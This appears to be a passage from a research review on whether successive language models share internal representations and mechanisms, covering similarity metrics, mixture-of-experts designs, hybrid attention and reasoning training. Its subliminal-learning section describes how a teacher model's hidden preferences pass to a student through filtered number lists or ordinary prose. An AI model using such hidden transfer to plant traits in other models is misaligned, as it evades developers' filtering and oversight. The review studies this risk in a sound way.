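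On 10,000 sentences from the web, the average correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs, 0.31 for neighbourhoods of 2,000 sentences, and about 0.10 for neighbourhoods of 50. The models were fairly consistent in placing a sentence about football far from one about tax law, but much less consistent in how they arranged the sentences about football.

This seems to contradict Gröger and colleagues, who found that local agreement was the part that held up. But they asked whether agreement rises with capability, while Wu and Khosla asked how high it is for a given pair of models. Invented numbers show how both can be right:

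| | Two weaker models | Two stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among close sentences | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Agreement over all sentences | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Only agreement among close sentences rises with capability, but it is far lower than overall agreement in both columns. The two studies also measure local agreement differently. Gröger and colleagues count shared neighbours, while Wu and Khosla compare the order of distances. Gröger and colleagues also found that models share neighbours without sharing the distances between them.

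The figure of 0.10 may be somewhat too low. The distances between close sentences differ only slightly, so a little noise is enough to change their order. Selecting pairs that are close in one model also brings in pairs that are close there only because the two models differ. Wu and Khosla give an artificial example with perfect local agreement and poor global agreement, which shows that the formula doesn't force the result, but they don't estimate how much these two effects lower the figure.

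Another test examined what the agreement depends on by comparing one model's arrangement of the original sentences with another model's arrangement of altered versions. Changing "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president" made almost no difference to the agreement. Changes involving negation, such as replacing "Nobody is riding the bicycle" with "A person is riding the bicycle", cut it from 0.43 to 0.18. Scrambling the words cut it from 0.47 to 0.22, so the agreement depends on more than which words are present.

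Some of what the models share has little to do with meaning, though. When both received lists of invented words, agreement was still 0.31, compared with about 0.48 for real sentences with one word replaced by an invented one. Agreement on meaningless strings is hard to attribute to a shared model of reality, and could come from spelling, length or the way the models split unfamiliar words into tokens. A model and its successor could therefore have a high overall score and still differ in how they distinguish who did what to whom.

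### Before and after the decision

Similarity can also change from layer to layer. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 16 language models. They recorded the activations at the last token of each problem, before the model began its answer. They define the decision point as the first layer where a simple classifier can use the activations to predict, better than chance, whether the model will answer correctly.

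The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The gap exceeded 0.40 in 89 of 91 pairs. Usama and Chang call it a "generation gap", where "generation" means producing output, not a generation of models.

These are raw scores, and with only 800 inputs, some of the 0.875 is probably chance. Width alone can't explain the drop, because a transformer's layers all have the same width. The size of the drop is less certain, because the paper elsewhere gives an average of 0.917 for "deep layers", which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 unless nearly all the divergence happens close to the output. Layers there prepare the next token, and models with different vocabularies and answer styles might differ there even if they reached the answer in the same way. So the result is some evidence that models reason differently, but it could partly reflect differences in how they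 express an answer.

Usama and Chang also found more similarity on problems that most models got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). Neighbour overlap showed the same pattern, as did two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. If models grew alike because they were representing reality more accurately, one would expect more similarity on the problems that most got right. Only mathematics showed this, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work similarly, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

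### What untrained models show

Usama and Chang also gave the same problems to untrained, randomly initialised versions of 14 of the models. The untrained networks were more similar to one another than the trained ones, with an average CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612, and neighbour overlap of 0.592 compared with 0.435. Usama and Chang conclude that models start out similar and that training makes them less so.

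Chance could account for part of the CKA figure. Gröger and colleagues fed the same random inputs to unrelated random networks and found that raw CKA rose with width, while calibrated CKA stayed at zero. But chance can't account for the neighbour overlap, which would be less than 0.01 by chance with 800 problems and five neighbours. Untrained networks must be preserving some structure already in the inputs. The problems come from four benchmarks with different formats and lengths, and even a random network is likely to place similarly worded problems close together.

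Shuffling doesn't remove this kind of similarity, because it depends on the correct pairing. Two networks that have learned nothing can therefore have a calibrated score well above zero. Chance and shared inputs need separate controls, and few studies of convergence have both.

Trained models may still have learned something in common, even though untrained networks are more alike on average. Untrained networks may agree closely on surface features such as format, while trained networks agree somewhat less closely but on many more features. A single average doesn't separate these two kinds of agreement. To do so, researchers could remove the part of each trained model's similarity structure that an untrained copy already has, then compare what is left.

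The ranking also depends on which layers are compared. In the middle layers, trained models had an average CKA of 0.944, higher than the untrained average of 0.864. The untrained baseline also doesn't bear directly on the trend with scale, which concerns differences among trained models. The safest conclusion is that a raw score of 0.8 or 0.9 is weak evidence of learned convergence.

### Which models the studies covered

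| Study | Language models | Parameters | Released | MoE models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gröger and colleagues | 12, each compared with vision models | 0.6 to 65 billion | 2022–2023 | None | None |
| Koepke and colleagues | 55, each compared with vision models | 0.3 to 70 billion | 2022–2025 | Mixtral 8x7B, gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-20b and smaller models trained on R1's outputs |
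| Wu and Khosla | 16, compared with each other | Up to 7 billion | 2018–2024 | None | None |
| Usama and Chang | 16, compared with each other | 1.5 to 72 billion | 2023–2024 | None | None |

Half of Wu and Khosla's models are encoders such as BERT, an older design that processes a whole sentence at once. The other half process text from left to right, and this mix may lower the averages. In their experiments with millions of samples, Koepke and colleagues also used mainly older models, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA from 2023. They used newer models only to test the old trend.

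The largest model in the four studies is a dense 72-billion-parameter model from 2024. None of the studies includes a model with the fixed-size memory that many developers adopted in 2025 and 2026, and none compares a reasoning model with another language model. The evidence for convergence and the corrections to it therefore come mostly from models designed and trained in ways that frontier developers have since changed.

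### Comparisons of consecutive releases

There appears to be no published study that compares the representations of consecutive main releases in one lineage. The closest substitute compares weights. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) describes a score, called Trace, for working out whether two models are related. It averages 0.650 for models in the same series and 0.311 for models of independent origin. Four comparisons between Qwen2.5 and its successor Qwen3 averaged 0.479, almost exactly halfway:

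| Qwen2.5 model | Qwen3 model | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 14B | 0.310 |
| 7B | 8B | 0.441 |
| 14B | 8B | 0.576 |
| 14B | 14B | 0.588 |

The two series differ in architecture and pretraining data, yet their weights are on average more alike than those of unrelated models. This fits the inheritance view, although the score doesn't show what the two series have in common. The lowest-scoring pair is no more alike than unrelated models, and four pairs from one developer are too few to generalise from. Weights are also an indirect guide to representations, because two networks can have different weights and still arrange their inputs in the same way.

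A single similarity score between a model and its successor would be hard to interpret, even if someone published one. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, measured raw CKA between 23 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Models from the same family were usually more similar than models from different families, but the lowest score, 0.106, was between the 4-billion and 12-billion versions of Gemma 3. That figure averages over all pairs of layers, including pairs that wouldn't be expected to match, so even a model compared with itself scores below 1. Matching each layer with its best counterpart raised the Gemma score to 0.288, which was still the lowest. Either the two models are quite different inside, or CKA is measuring an unimportant difference. Usama and Chang acknowledge that CKA can change under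 transformations that don't affect a network's behaviour. A researcher who found a score of 0.1 between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 would need to check how much models of different sizes differ within each generation before attributing it to the new recipe.

Much of the material for a better comparison already exists. Usama and Chang's set includes the 2-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 1 and Gemma 2, but they don't report a separate score for that pair. Koepke and colleagues extracted activations from Llama 2, Llama 3, and three generations each of Gemma and Olmo, but compared each model only with DINOv2. Olmo would be a particularly good starting point because its developers publish the training recipe, so researchers could see which changes to the recipe came with which differences between models. The 60% agreement between the two sizes of OpenLLaMA gives a rough idea of what to expect when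 the recipe hardly changes.

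## Whether a different architecture or data mixture gives different internals

Even a good comparison between a model and its successor couldn't show which of the many changes made them differ. Researchers need experiments that vary one part of a model's design or training and hold the rest fixed. Some such experiments exist for mixture-of-experts (MoE) designs, newer kinds of attention and training data, though most use small models.

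### How an MoE layer works

An MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward network of a dense layer with several smaller ones, called experts, and its router scores each expert for the token at hand. The layer runs only the experts with the highest scores, turns those scores into weights, and adds up the weighted outputs:

$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,E_i(x).$$

Here $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i$ is its weight, which is zero for every expert that doesn't run. Suppose a layer has four experts and runs two of them, and that each output is a single number:

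| Expert | Router score | Weight | Output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 0 | not computed | 0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 0.73 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | not computed | 0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.27 | −4 | −1.1 |

The weight of expert 2 is $e^{3}/(e^{3}+e^{2})\approx 0.73$, and the layer's output is about 6.2. Expert 1's score was just too low for it to be selected. If a slightly different input lowered expert 4's score to 1.8, expert 1 would replace it, and if expert 1's output were 6, the layer's output would jump to 9.0. A dense layer has no such jumps, because the same network runs for every input.

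### Superposition

A feature is a direction in a model's activations that stands for something about the input, such as the text being in French. A layer with 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to one another, but models seem to represent many more features than that by using directions that overlap. This is called superposition.

In superposition, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the network takes the inner product of its activations with that feature's direction. When only feature A is present, the inner product is 1 for A and −0.5 for the other two, which the network can set to zero. When A and B are both present, the inner product for each is only 0.5 because they interfere with each other. So superposition works well for features that rarely occur together. It also makes single neurons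 respond to several unrelated things, which makes them harder for researchers to interpret.

An MoE model might need less superposition, because features that go to different experts can't interfere with each other. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested this with toy networks trained to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. One dense network had six dimensions for 20 features. The matching MoE network split six dimensions evenly among three experts and ran one expert at a time. The dense network represented 10 features, any of which could interfere with any other. The MoE network represented 8, with interference only between features in the same expert.

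In a larger test, with 100 features and 20 dimensions in total, the dense network stored the most features per dimension. The number fell as the researchers divided the same dimensions among 4, 10 and then 20 experts. The dense network also reconstructed its input more accurately, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. So the architecture can affect which features a network has, as well as how it stores them, because a network that avoids overlap may have to leave some features out. A frontier MoE model has far more total parameters than a dense model that takes the same compute to run, so it may be able to avoid overlap without leaving features out.

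The router's starting values strongly influenced which expert stored which feature. When Chaudhari and colleagues assigned features to experts at the outset, each expert tended to store the most important of its assigned features cleanly. With ordinary random starting values, 461 of 1,000 experts stored no feature cleanly. Two MoE models made by the same recipe could therefore store the same feature in different experts. The toy networks have no attention and only artificial features, and the researchers say it is uncertain whether the results carry over to real models.

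### Single neurons in real MoE models

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in 12 language models, six dense and six MoE. They chose 58 concepts, such as verbs, LaTeX fractions and loops in computer code, and tested how few neurons they needed to detect each one:

1. Collect 5,000 tokens, half of which are examples of the concept. For an expert, keep only the tokens that the router sends to it.
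2. Find the $k$ neurons whose average activity differs most between examples and non-examples, with $k$ ranging from 1 to 64.
3. Train a simple classifier on those neurons alone, and score it on tokens held back from training.
4. Repeat this for every layer, and for every expert in an MoE model, and report the best score.

If a classifier that reads one neuron detects a concept almost as well as one that reads 64, that neuron is more or less dedicated to the concept. This was often the case in the MoE models. In the dense models, the classifier usually did much worse with one neuron, and its score recovered as it used more. The effect was larger in models that ran a smaller share of their experts. Neurons were less cleanly dedicated to single concepts in Mixtral 8x7B, which runs two of eight experts, than in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs eight of 128.

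The comparison within the OLMo family controls for size best. OLMoE-1B-7B has about 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion per token. Its neurons were cleaner than those of OLMo-7B, a dense model that has about as many parameters and uses all of them for every token. Total parameter count therefore doesn't explain the difference. But Herbst and colleagues didn't match the models by training data, so different data could account for some of it.

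The scoring also favours MoE models. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts, which gives it 1,024 chances to produce the best score for a concept, while OLMo-7B has 32, one per layer. (Searching over many pairs of layers inflates similarity scores in the same way.) The number of chances also rises with the number of experts, from 256 in Mixtral to 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which could explain part of the trend among MoE models. And because the router sends each expert only some of the tokens, a neuron that looks clean inside its expert might respond to many other things if the expert received every token. Real MoE models probably do store concepts more cleanly, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

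### Different storage or different features?

An MoE model could store concepts more cleanly than a dense model and still represent the same concepts. For example, a dense model might spread "LaTeX fraction" over thirty neurons while an MoE model uses one. The dense models' scores recovered with more neurons, which suggests that the models differ mostly in how they store the concepts. However, a list of 58 concepts chosen in advance can't reveal a concept that only one model has.

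Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) addressed this more directly in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*. They trained two five-layer models, one dense and one MoE, on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and simple stories, with each using the same number of parameters per token. They then trained a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary of features for two models, on the third layer of each. They classed 18,940 features (about 82%) as shared, 3,226 as specific to the dense model and 910 as specific to the MoE model. The MoE model had fewer features of its own, as one might expect from the toy networks.

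This is not good evidence that the two designs mostly learn the same features, because the label "shared" is unreliable. A feature counts as shared if it has similar strength in both models, but many of the shared features pointed in unrelated or even opposite directions. The researchers took this as a sign that an ordinary crosscoder overestimates sharing, so they forced some of the features to point the same way in both models. But two separately trained models have no common coordinates, so the same concept could easily point in different directions in each. We therefore can't use the directions to determine how many features the models share, and forcing them to match may have distorted the count. The researchers also did not check what the features meant.

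Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, studied much larger models and did check what the features meant. Their crosscoder reserves part of its dictionary for each model, which makes differences easier to find but produces more false positives. In a comparison with a dense model, the MoE model gpt-oss-20b had a feature of its own that controlled whether it refused to reproduce copyrighted text. Between two dense models, Qwen3-8B had features for alignment with Chinese Communist Party positions, and Llama 3.1 8B had one for American exceptionalism. Strengthening or weakening these features mostly changed the models' answers as expected.

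These differences seem to come from the training data and post-training rather than the architecture. Two models differed in their political features even though both were dense, and a router wouldn't make a model refuse to quote a novel. The comparisons can't prove this, because they varied architecture, data and post-training together. But the evidence so far fits the view that MoE mainly changes where and how cleanly a model stores its features, and that most of the features are the same.

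### Linear, hybrid and sparse attention

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, compared transformers with Mamba models, which use linear attention (a fixed-size memory) throughout. In the transformers, a single direction accounted for a large share of the variation in the activations, while in the Mamba models the variation was spread much more evenly. In Jamba2, a hybrid, the dominant direction grew stronger after each attention layer and faded over the Mamba layers that followed. Since both kinds of layer are in the same model, this is fairly good evidence that attention causes the dominant direction.

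The difference seems to matter little for what the models know. Classifiers needed about the same number of dimensions to read facts, such as a person's occupation, from transformers as from Mamba models, and removing the transformer's dominant directions did no more damage than removing Mamba's. The transformer Pythia and a Mamba model of the same size also shared many nearest neighbours. After the researchers evened out the variation, CKA was high for sentences about one kind of fact but low for general text. This resembles what Gröger and colleagues found between language and vision models.

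*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) reports that an earlier study by Wang and colleagues found broadly similar features in a small Mamba model and Pythia. This evidence concerns representations rather than mechanisms.

Only one study, *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026), examines a mechanism in hybrid models in detail. The researchers gave models a list of eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and asked for the value of one word. An attention layer finds the answer by comparing a query, which describes what to look for, with the keys of earlier tokens. In Qwen3.5-9B, removing the first block of linear layers cut accuracy from 100% to about 1%. This suggests that the hybrid's few full-attention layers don't find the answer alone, even though they can look up individual tokens.

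A later block of linear layers builds the query. The researchers took that block's output while the model answered a question about "banana" and inserted it while the model answered one about "ginger". The model then gave the value for "banana" in 97% to 99% of cases. No other block had this effect.

Granite 4.0, a hybrid from IBM with a different kind of linear layer, works similarly. When Zeng and colleagues replaced its query-building blocks with Qwen's, without changing either model's weights, it still answered correctly 92% to 94% of the time. The two developers' models share a mechanism closely enough to exchange parts, which supports the idea that models can converge on mechanisms as well as representations.

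Hybrid models converge on a similar mechanism, but Qwen3 has no linear layers, so some other part of it must build the query. A researcher who had located that part in Qwen3 would have to search again in Qwen3.5, even if both models answered every question correctly. The mechanism also changes with scale. In the smallest Qwen3.5 model, removing the query-building block cut accuracy to 13%. In the 9-billion-parameter model, accuracy stayed at 100% because later layers compensated. The larger models spread query-building over a chain of blocks.

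Hybrids don't all retrieve information the same way, either. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) sorts models' answers by which of three known retrieval mechanisms they fit. Qwen3.5 4B fell within the range of ordinary transformers, but nearly half of the answers from Granite 4.0 1B and RecurrentGemma 2B, a Google hybrid, fit none of the three. This could mean these models use an unknown mechanism, or only that they are small.

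For models with linear layers throughout, even the cause of their failures is unclear. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) points out that accuracy alone can't show whether such a model failed to store a fact in its memory or failed to read it back. None of these studies covers sparse attention, in which the model selects a few earlier tokens to read in full. A model with sparse attention still looks up individual tokens, so the basic operation may be the same, but the selection step is new and could cause other failures.

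### Changing the data and keeping the architecture

Huh and colleagues argued that models converge partly because they learn to do more of the same tasks. Another explanation is that they train on much of the same text. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested both explanations in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* by training pairs of small networks with identical architectures, including image classifiers and GPT-style language models.

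In the first set of experiments, each pair of networks trained on the same image classes or the same body of text, but shared anywhere from none to all of the individual examples. Their similarity, measured by CKA, generally rose with the overlap. The second set varied how many whole classes or text collections the two networks shared, which is closer to changing a data mixture. Similarity usually rose with overlap here too, but for two of the image collections it fell when measured on images like those used in training.

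Networks that share classes also share examples, so a third experiment trained both networks on the same pictures of coloured shapes and digits and varied only the labels. At one extreme, one network learned to name the shape and the other to name the digit. At the other, both learned to name shape, digit and colour. The more their tasks overlapped, the more similar the networks became, as Huh and colleagues predicted.

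To compare the causes, Li and colleagues calculated the mutual information between overlap and similarity, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other:

| What the two networks share to varying degrees | Mutual information with similarity |
|---|---|
| Individual examples | 0.360 |
| Tasks, with identical images | 0.566 |
| Tasks and examples together | 0.747 |

These figures measure how closely similarity tracks overlap, not how much similarity changes. They also come from different datasets and networks, so the ranking is only suggestive. Width inflates raw CKA, but this matters less here because the architecture is the same within each experiment.

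The results count against the claim that models converge on a representation determined by the world alone. Two networks with the same design, trained on the same pictures, ended up less alike because they learned different labels. But these networks learned a few narrow tasks, and Huh and colleagues limit their hypothesis to systems that are good at many. Even with more code and mathematics, a frontier model's new data mixture may still contain much of the old one, so its effect could be far smaller than in these experiments. No one seems to have measured that effect at frontier scale.

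The order of the data can also matter. In *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), small transformers learned an artificial grammar, and some of them trained on one part of it first. Those models ended up more similar to one another across random seeds than the others did, although all the models trained on the same total number of sentences. The result may not hold for larger models, but it is relevant because developers now divide pretraining into stages with different data mixtures.

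### Subliminal learning

Experiments on subliminal learning test how much two models have in common. Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, for example, and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. After discarding any output that contained something other than numbers, they trained a "student" model on the rest. The student often came to prefer owls too. Such transfer did not work between models with different starting weights, according to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026).

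Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason why a shared start should help. Here is a simplified version. Let $\Delta$ be the small change to the weights that gives the teacher its preference, and let the matrix $J$ describe how the outputs on number lists respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about $J\Delta$. A student with the original weights takes a small training step of size $\eta$ to close that gap, and the step comes to $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. Its overlap with the teacher's own change is

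$$\Delta\cdot\big(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\big)=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ge 0.$$

So learning to imitate the teacher's numbers never moves the student away from the teacher's change, and usually moves it closer. A student with different weights has a different $J$, so the guarantee doesn't hold.

Subliminal learning is closer to a test of whether models inherited the same weights than of whether they converged on the same picture of reality. The link between owls and certain numbers is an accident of one particular set of weights, not a fact about the world. A model that inherited those weights would share the link, but convergence alone would give no reason to expect it.

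Later work at first seemed to confirm the need for a common origin. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues tried to pass three animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo models, but none transferred in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that even a skill can pass between copies of one model. A Qwen3.6 teacher trained to count letters wrote answers to unrelated instructions, and a student copy trained on those answers became better at counting letters. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, although it reached 80.9% when trained on the task directly.

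Tang and colleagues then varied what teacher and student had in common, using small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They counted how often a student ended up with a stronger preference than every control student:

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
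| Pythia: different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same starting weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: different starting weights, same training text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row shows more transfer than chance, so transfer doesn't strictly require shared starting weights. But it is much stronger within a single model, and the medians exclude runs that failed to beat the controls. The accidental links seem to depend more on the finished weights than on either the starting weights or the training data alone. In OLMo, sharing training text increased transfer slightly more than sharing starting weights.

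Part of the transfer between different models may come simply from how often the teacher used each number. When the researchers replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only those frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the same-model effect, while OLMo students acquired 5% to 36%.

Transfer was also easier when the student learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of its written output. A preference for bears then passed between two successive generations, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. This is weak evidence of continuity, because the probabilities include those for the word "bear", so the student can learn the preference quite directly. When the researchers excluded the names of animals, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one.

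Researchers have also disagreed about whether subliminal learning is robust. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed the effect to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that restricts how the weights can change. They found no transfer when they trained all the weights freely, and transfer mostly vanished when the system prompt at test time differed from the one used in training. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, showed that the lack of transfer under full training depended on the settings. With 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time under the most restrictive form of LoRA and 3% of the time under full training. With far more data, full training transferred the preference too. Tang and colleagues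 also obtained transfer without LoRA. So the effect is real, but its strength depends heavily on how the student is trained.

A developer that trains a successor on its predecessor's text probably runs the highest risk of passing on hidden traits when the successor also starts from the predecessor's weights. Starting from new weights makes the risk much lower when the text consists of number lists. Hidden traits are harder to filter out of ordinary prose. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers everyday questions and the researchers remove every answer that mentions its preference, yet the preference can still pass to an unrelated model. Feng and colleagues attribute this to faint traces in the wording, which people and other models can often spot.

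## Whether reasoning training adds mechanisms or reuses old ones

A reasoning model usually starts from a base model's weights and keeps the same architecture, so any difference in their mechanisms must come from the additional training. If that training mostly teaches the model when to use abilities it already has, findings about the base model's internals should largely hold for the reasoning model, but not if it builds new mechanisms.

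### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Researchers call the usual training method for reasoning models reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because a program can check the answers. One round goes like this:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, typically 8 or 16. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differ.
2. A program checks each final answer and scores it 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program ignores the working.
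3. Training adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.
4. The updated model moves on to other problems, and its next attempts come from its new probabilities.

GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, compares each attempt at a problem with the average for its group. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer counts for 0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25, before a final rescaling. If all eight are wrong, each counts for 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these are the problems on which the model most needs a new way of reasoning.

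The score also depends only on how often the model is right, so a model with two good methods for a problem can lose one without lowering its score, as long as the other still works.

Developers can instead use distillation, which means fine-tuning one model, the student, on another model's worked answers. These answers may contain text that the student would never have written itself, so it can learn new methods from them.

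### Steering a base model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to make base models reason without changing their weights. They used nine pairs of models, each with a base model and a reasoning model made from it. Four of the reasoning models came from the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) project, which trained them using only reinforcement learning. Four had trained on worked answers from DeepSeek R1. The ninth, QwQ-32B, had trained on worked answers and then by reinforcement learning.

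For each pair, the researchers built a hybrid:

1. They collected sentences from the reasoning model's working and averaged its activations over each sentence. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes activations with a short list of features, sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 categories. Verifying a result and backtracking are examples of the kind of operation they were looking for.
2. They ran the reasoning model's text through the base model and noted where the two models would have chosen different next tokens.
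3. For each category, they learned one vector that, when added to the base model's activations about 37% of the way through its layers, made it more likely to choose the reasoning model's token. A small extra network set the strength.
4. The hybrid then solved new problems. Where both models preferred the same next token, it wrote that token. Where they disagreed, the reasoning model's activations selected a category, and the base model wrote the token with that category's vector added.

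The measure of success is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid recovers:

$$\frac{\text{hybrid}-\text{base}}{\text{reasoning model}-\text{base}}.$$

On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the largest ORZ pair scored 61.1% for the base model, 81.8% for the hybrid and 95.8% for the reasoning model. The hybrid recovered $20.7/34.7$, or about 60%. These are the shares for all nine pairs:

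| Reasoning model | Trained by | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 | Other competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 83% | 95% | 107% |
| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 71% | 83% | 88% |
| ORZ-7B | Reinforcement learning | 88% | 50% | 49% |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 94% | 60% | 49% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1's worked answers | −3% | 6% | −9% |
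| R1-Distill-8B | R1's worked answers | −3% | 1% | −6% |
| R1-Distill-14B | R1's worked answers | 22% | 18% | 15% |
| R1-Distill-32B | R1's worked answers | 32% | 15% | 13% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 29% | 14% | 16% |

Venhoff and colleagues report averages of about 76% for the four models trained purely by reinforcement learning and 11% for the four trained on R1's answers. The 11% matches the average of the first two tests, but the average of all three is 8.5%. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms the base model already has, while training on another model's answers also changes the mechanisms.

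The 32-billion-parameter models provide the cleanest comparison. ORZ-32B and R1-Distill-32B both start from Qwen2.5-32B and score similarly on MATH-500 (96% and 98%), but the hybrid recovered four times as much of the gap for ORZ-32B. The 1.5-billion-parameter pairs are harder to compare because they start from different base models and finish at 59% and 93%.

Control experiments on two of the ORZ pairs suggest that the gains depend on both the vectors' specific directions and the choice of category. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap on the first two tests. Choosing the category at random cut this to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the vectors with random directions made the base model perform worse than it did without steering. The ORZ hybrids steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens, so a handful of vectors could hardly have supplied the answers.

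But the hybrid still includes the reasoning model, which processes all the text so far and determines which operation comes next. If reinforcement learning trained it to detect that a calculation has gone wrong, that detection is itself a computation, but the experiment would count it as knowing "when". The conclusion is therefore narrower than the paper's title suggests. The base model can carry out the operations, but the reasoning model may have a new mechanism for choosing among them.

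Recovery on the competition problems also falls from around 100% for the smallest ORZ model to between 49% and 60% for the two largest. The smallest model gained only about 10 points from training, so its hybrid had little to recover. The larger models gained much more, and their hybrids fail to recover around half of it. That missing half could come from new mechanisms, or from finer control than a dozen vectors can provide.

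### When developers also train on worked answers

The 11% figure matters because developers often combine the two methods. Openly documented recipes such as Instella's put supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. QwQ-32B was trained in that order, and its hybrid recovered only about 20% of the gap. The 76% figure therefore applies to an unusual recipe that omits supervised fine-tuning, and a successor that learns from worked answers may have mechanisms that its base model lacked.

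Venhoff and colleagues caution that low recovery may only mean that their method failed to find good vectors. But their interpretation has some independent support. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a reader's summary of a study discussed below, reports that distilled models solved problems that their base models could not, even with many attempts, whereas models trained by reinforcement learning generally did not.

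The source of the worked answers probably matters too. R1 is far larger than its students and may use methods they lack. Recovery was higher for the larger students, and Venhoff and colleagues attribute this to larger base models already having more of the teacher's mechanisms. DeepSeek V4 learned from specialists trained from its own base model. If reinforcement learning gave those specialists few new mechanisms, imitating them should also add few. Nobody seems to have tested this.

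### Which decisions change

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined single tokens instead of categories of reasoning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated answers with the base model, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed.

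Borrowed tokens made up about 4% of the total and raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Still, answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so each contained roughly 250 borrowed ones. Each borrowed token also changes the text that the base model continues from. With them, the base model wrote answers nearly twice as long as before.

Simpler changes recovered much less:

| What the researchers did to the base model | Accuracy on AIME |
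|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% |
| Made every answer begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Did the same, and used the base model's own top choice wherever the models disagreed | 14.7% |
| Borrowed the trained model's choice wherever the models disagreed | 18.4% |
| Inserted "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.5% |

The trained model begins its answers with "Alright", and starting the base model's answers with the same word recovers 35% of the gain from training. This fits the view that the base model already has much of the ability and needs only a cue. The rest of the gain is harder to reproduce. The trained model uses "Wait" about six times per answer, but inserting the word by rule made the base model worse, presumably because the rule often interrupted reasoning that was going well.

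In one successful answer, the hybrid adds 404 and 405, then writes "Wait" and checks whether it has counted anything twice. But in a sample of successful answers, only 2.6% of the replacements were openings, pauses or the prefix "Re", while about 75% changed ordinary content words. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may make a model better at recognizing when its reasoning has gone wrong. If so, choosing when to intervene would be a substantial skill. Their study didn't examine the models' internals, so it can't show whether a new mechanism produces that skill.

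*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines how models internally represent errors in arithmetic. It concludes that reinforcement learning improves behaviour by changing the final output probabilities and leaves those representations largely unchanged. If that holds more widely, a trained model may detect the same errors as before but respond to them differently.

### Can the trained model solve anything new?

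Researchers have also argued about whether reinforcement learning widens the range of problems that a model can solve. They usually measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

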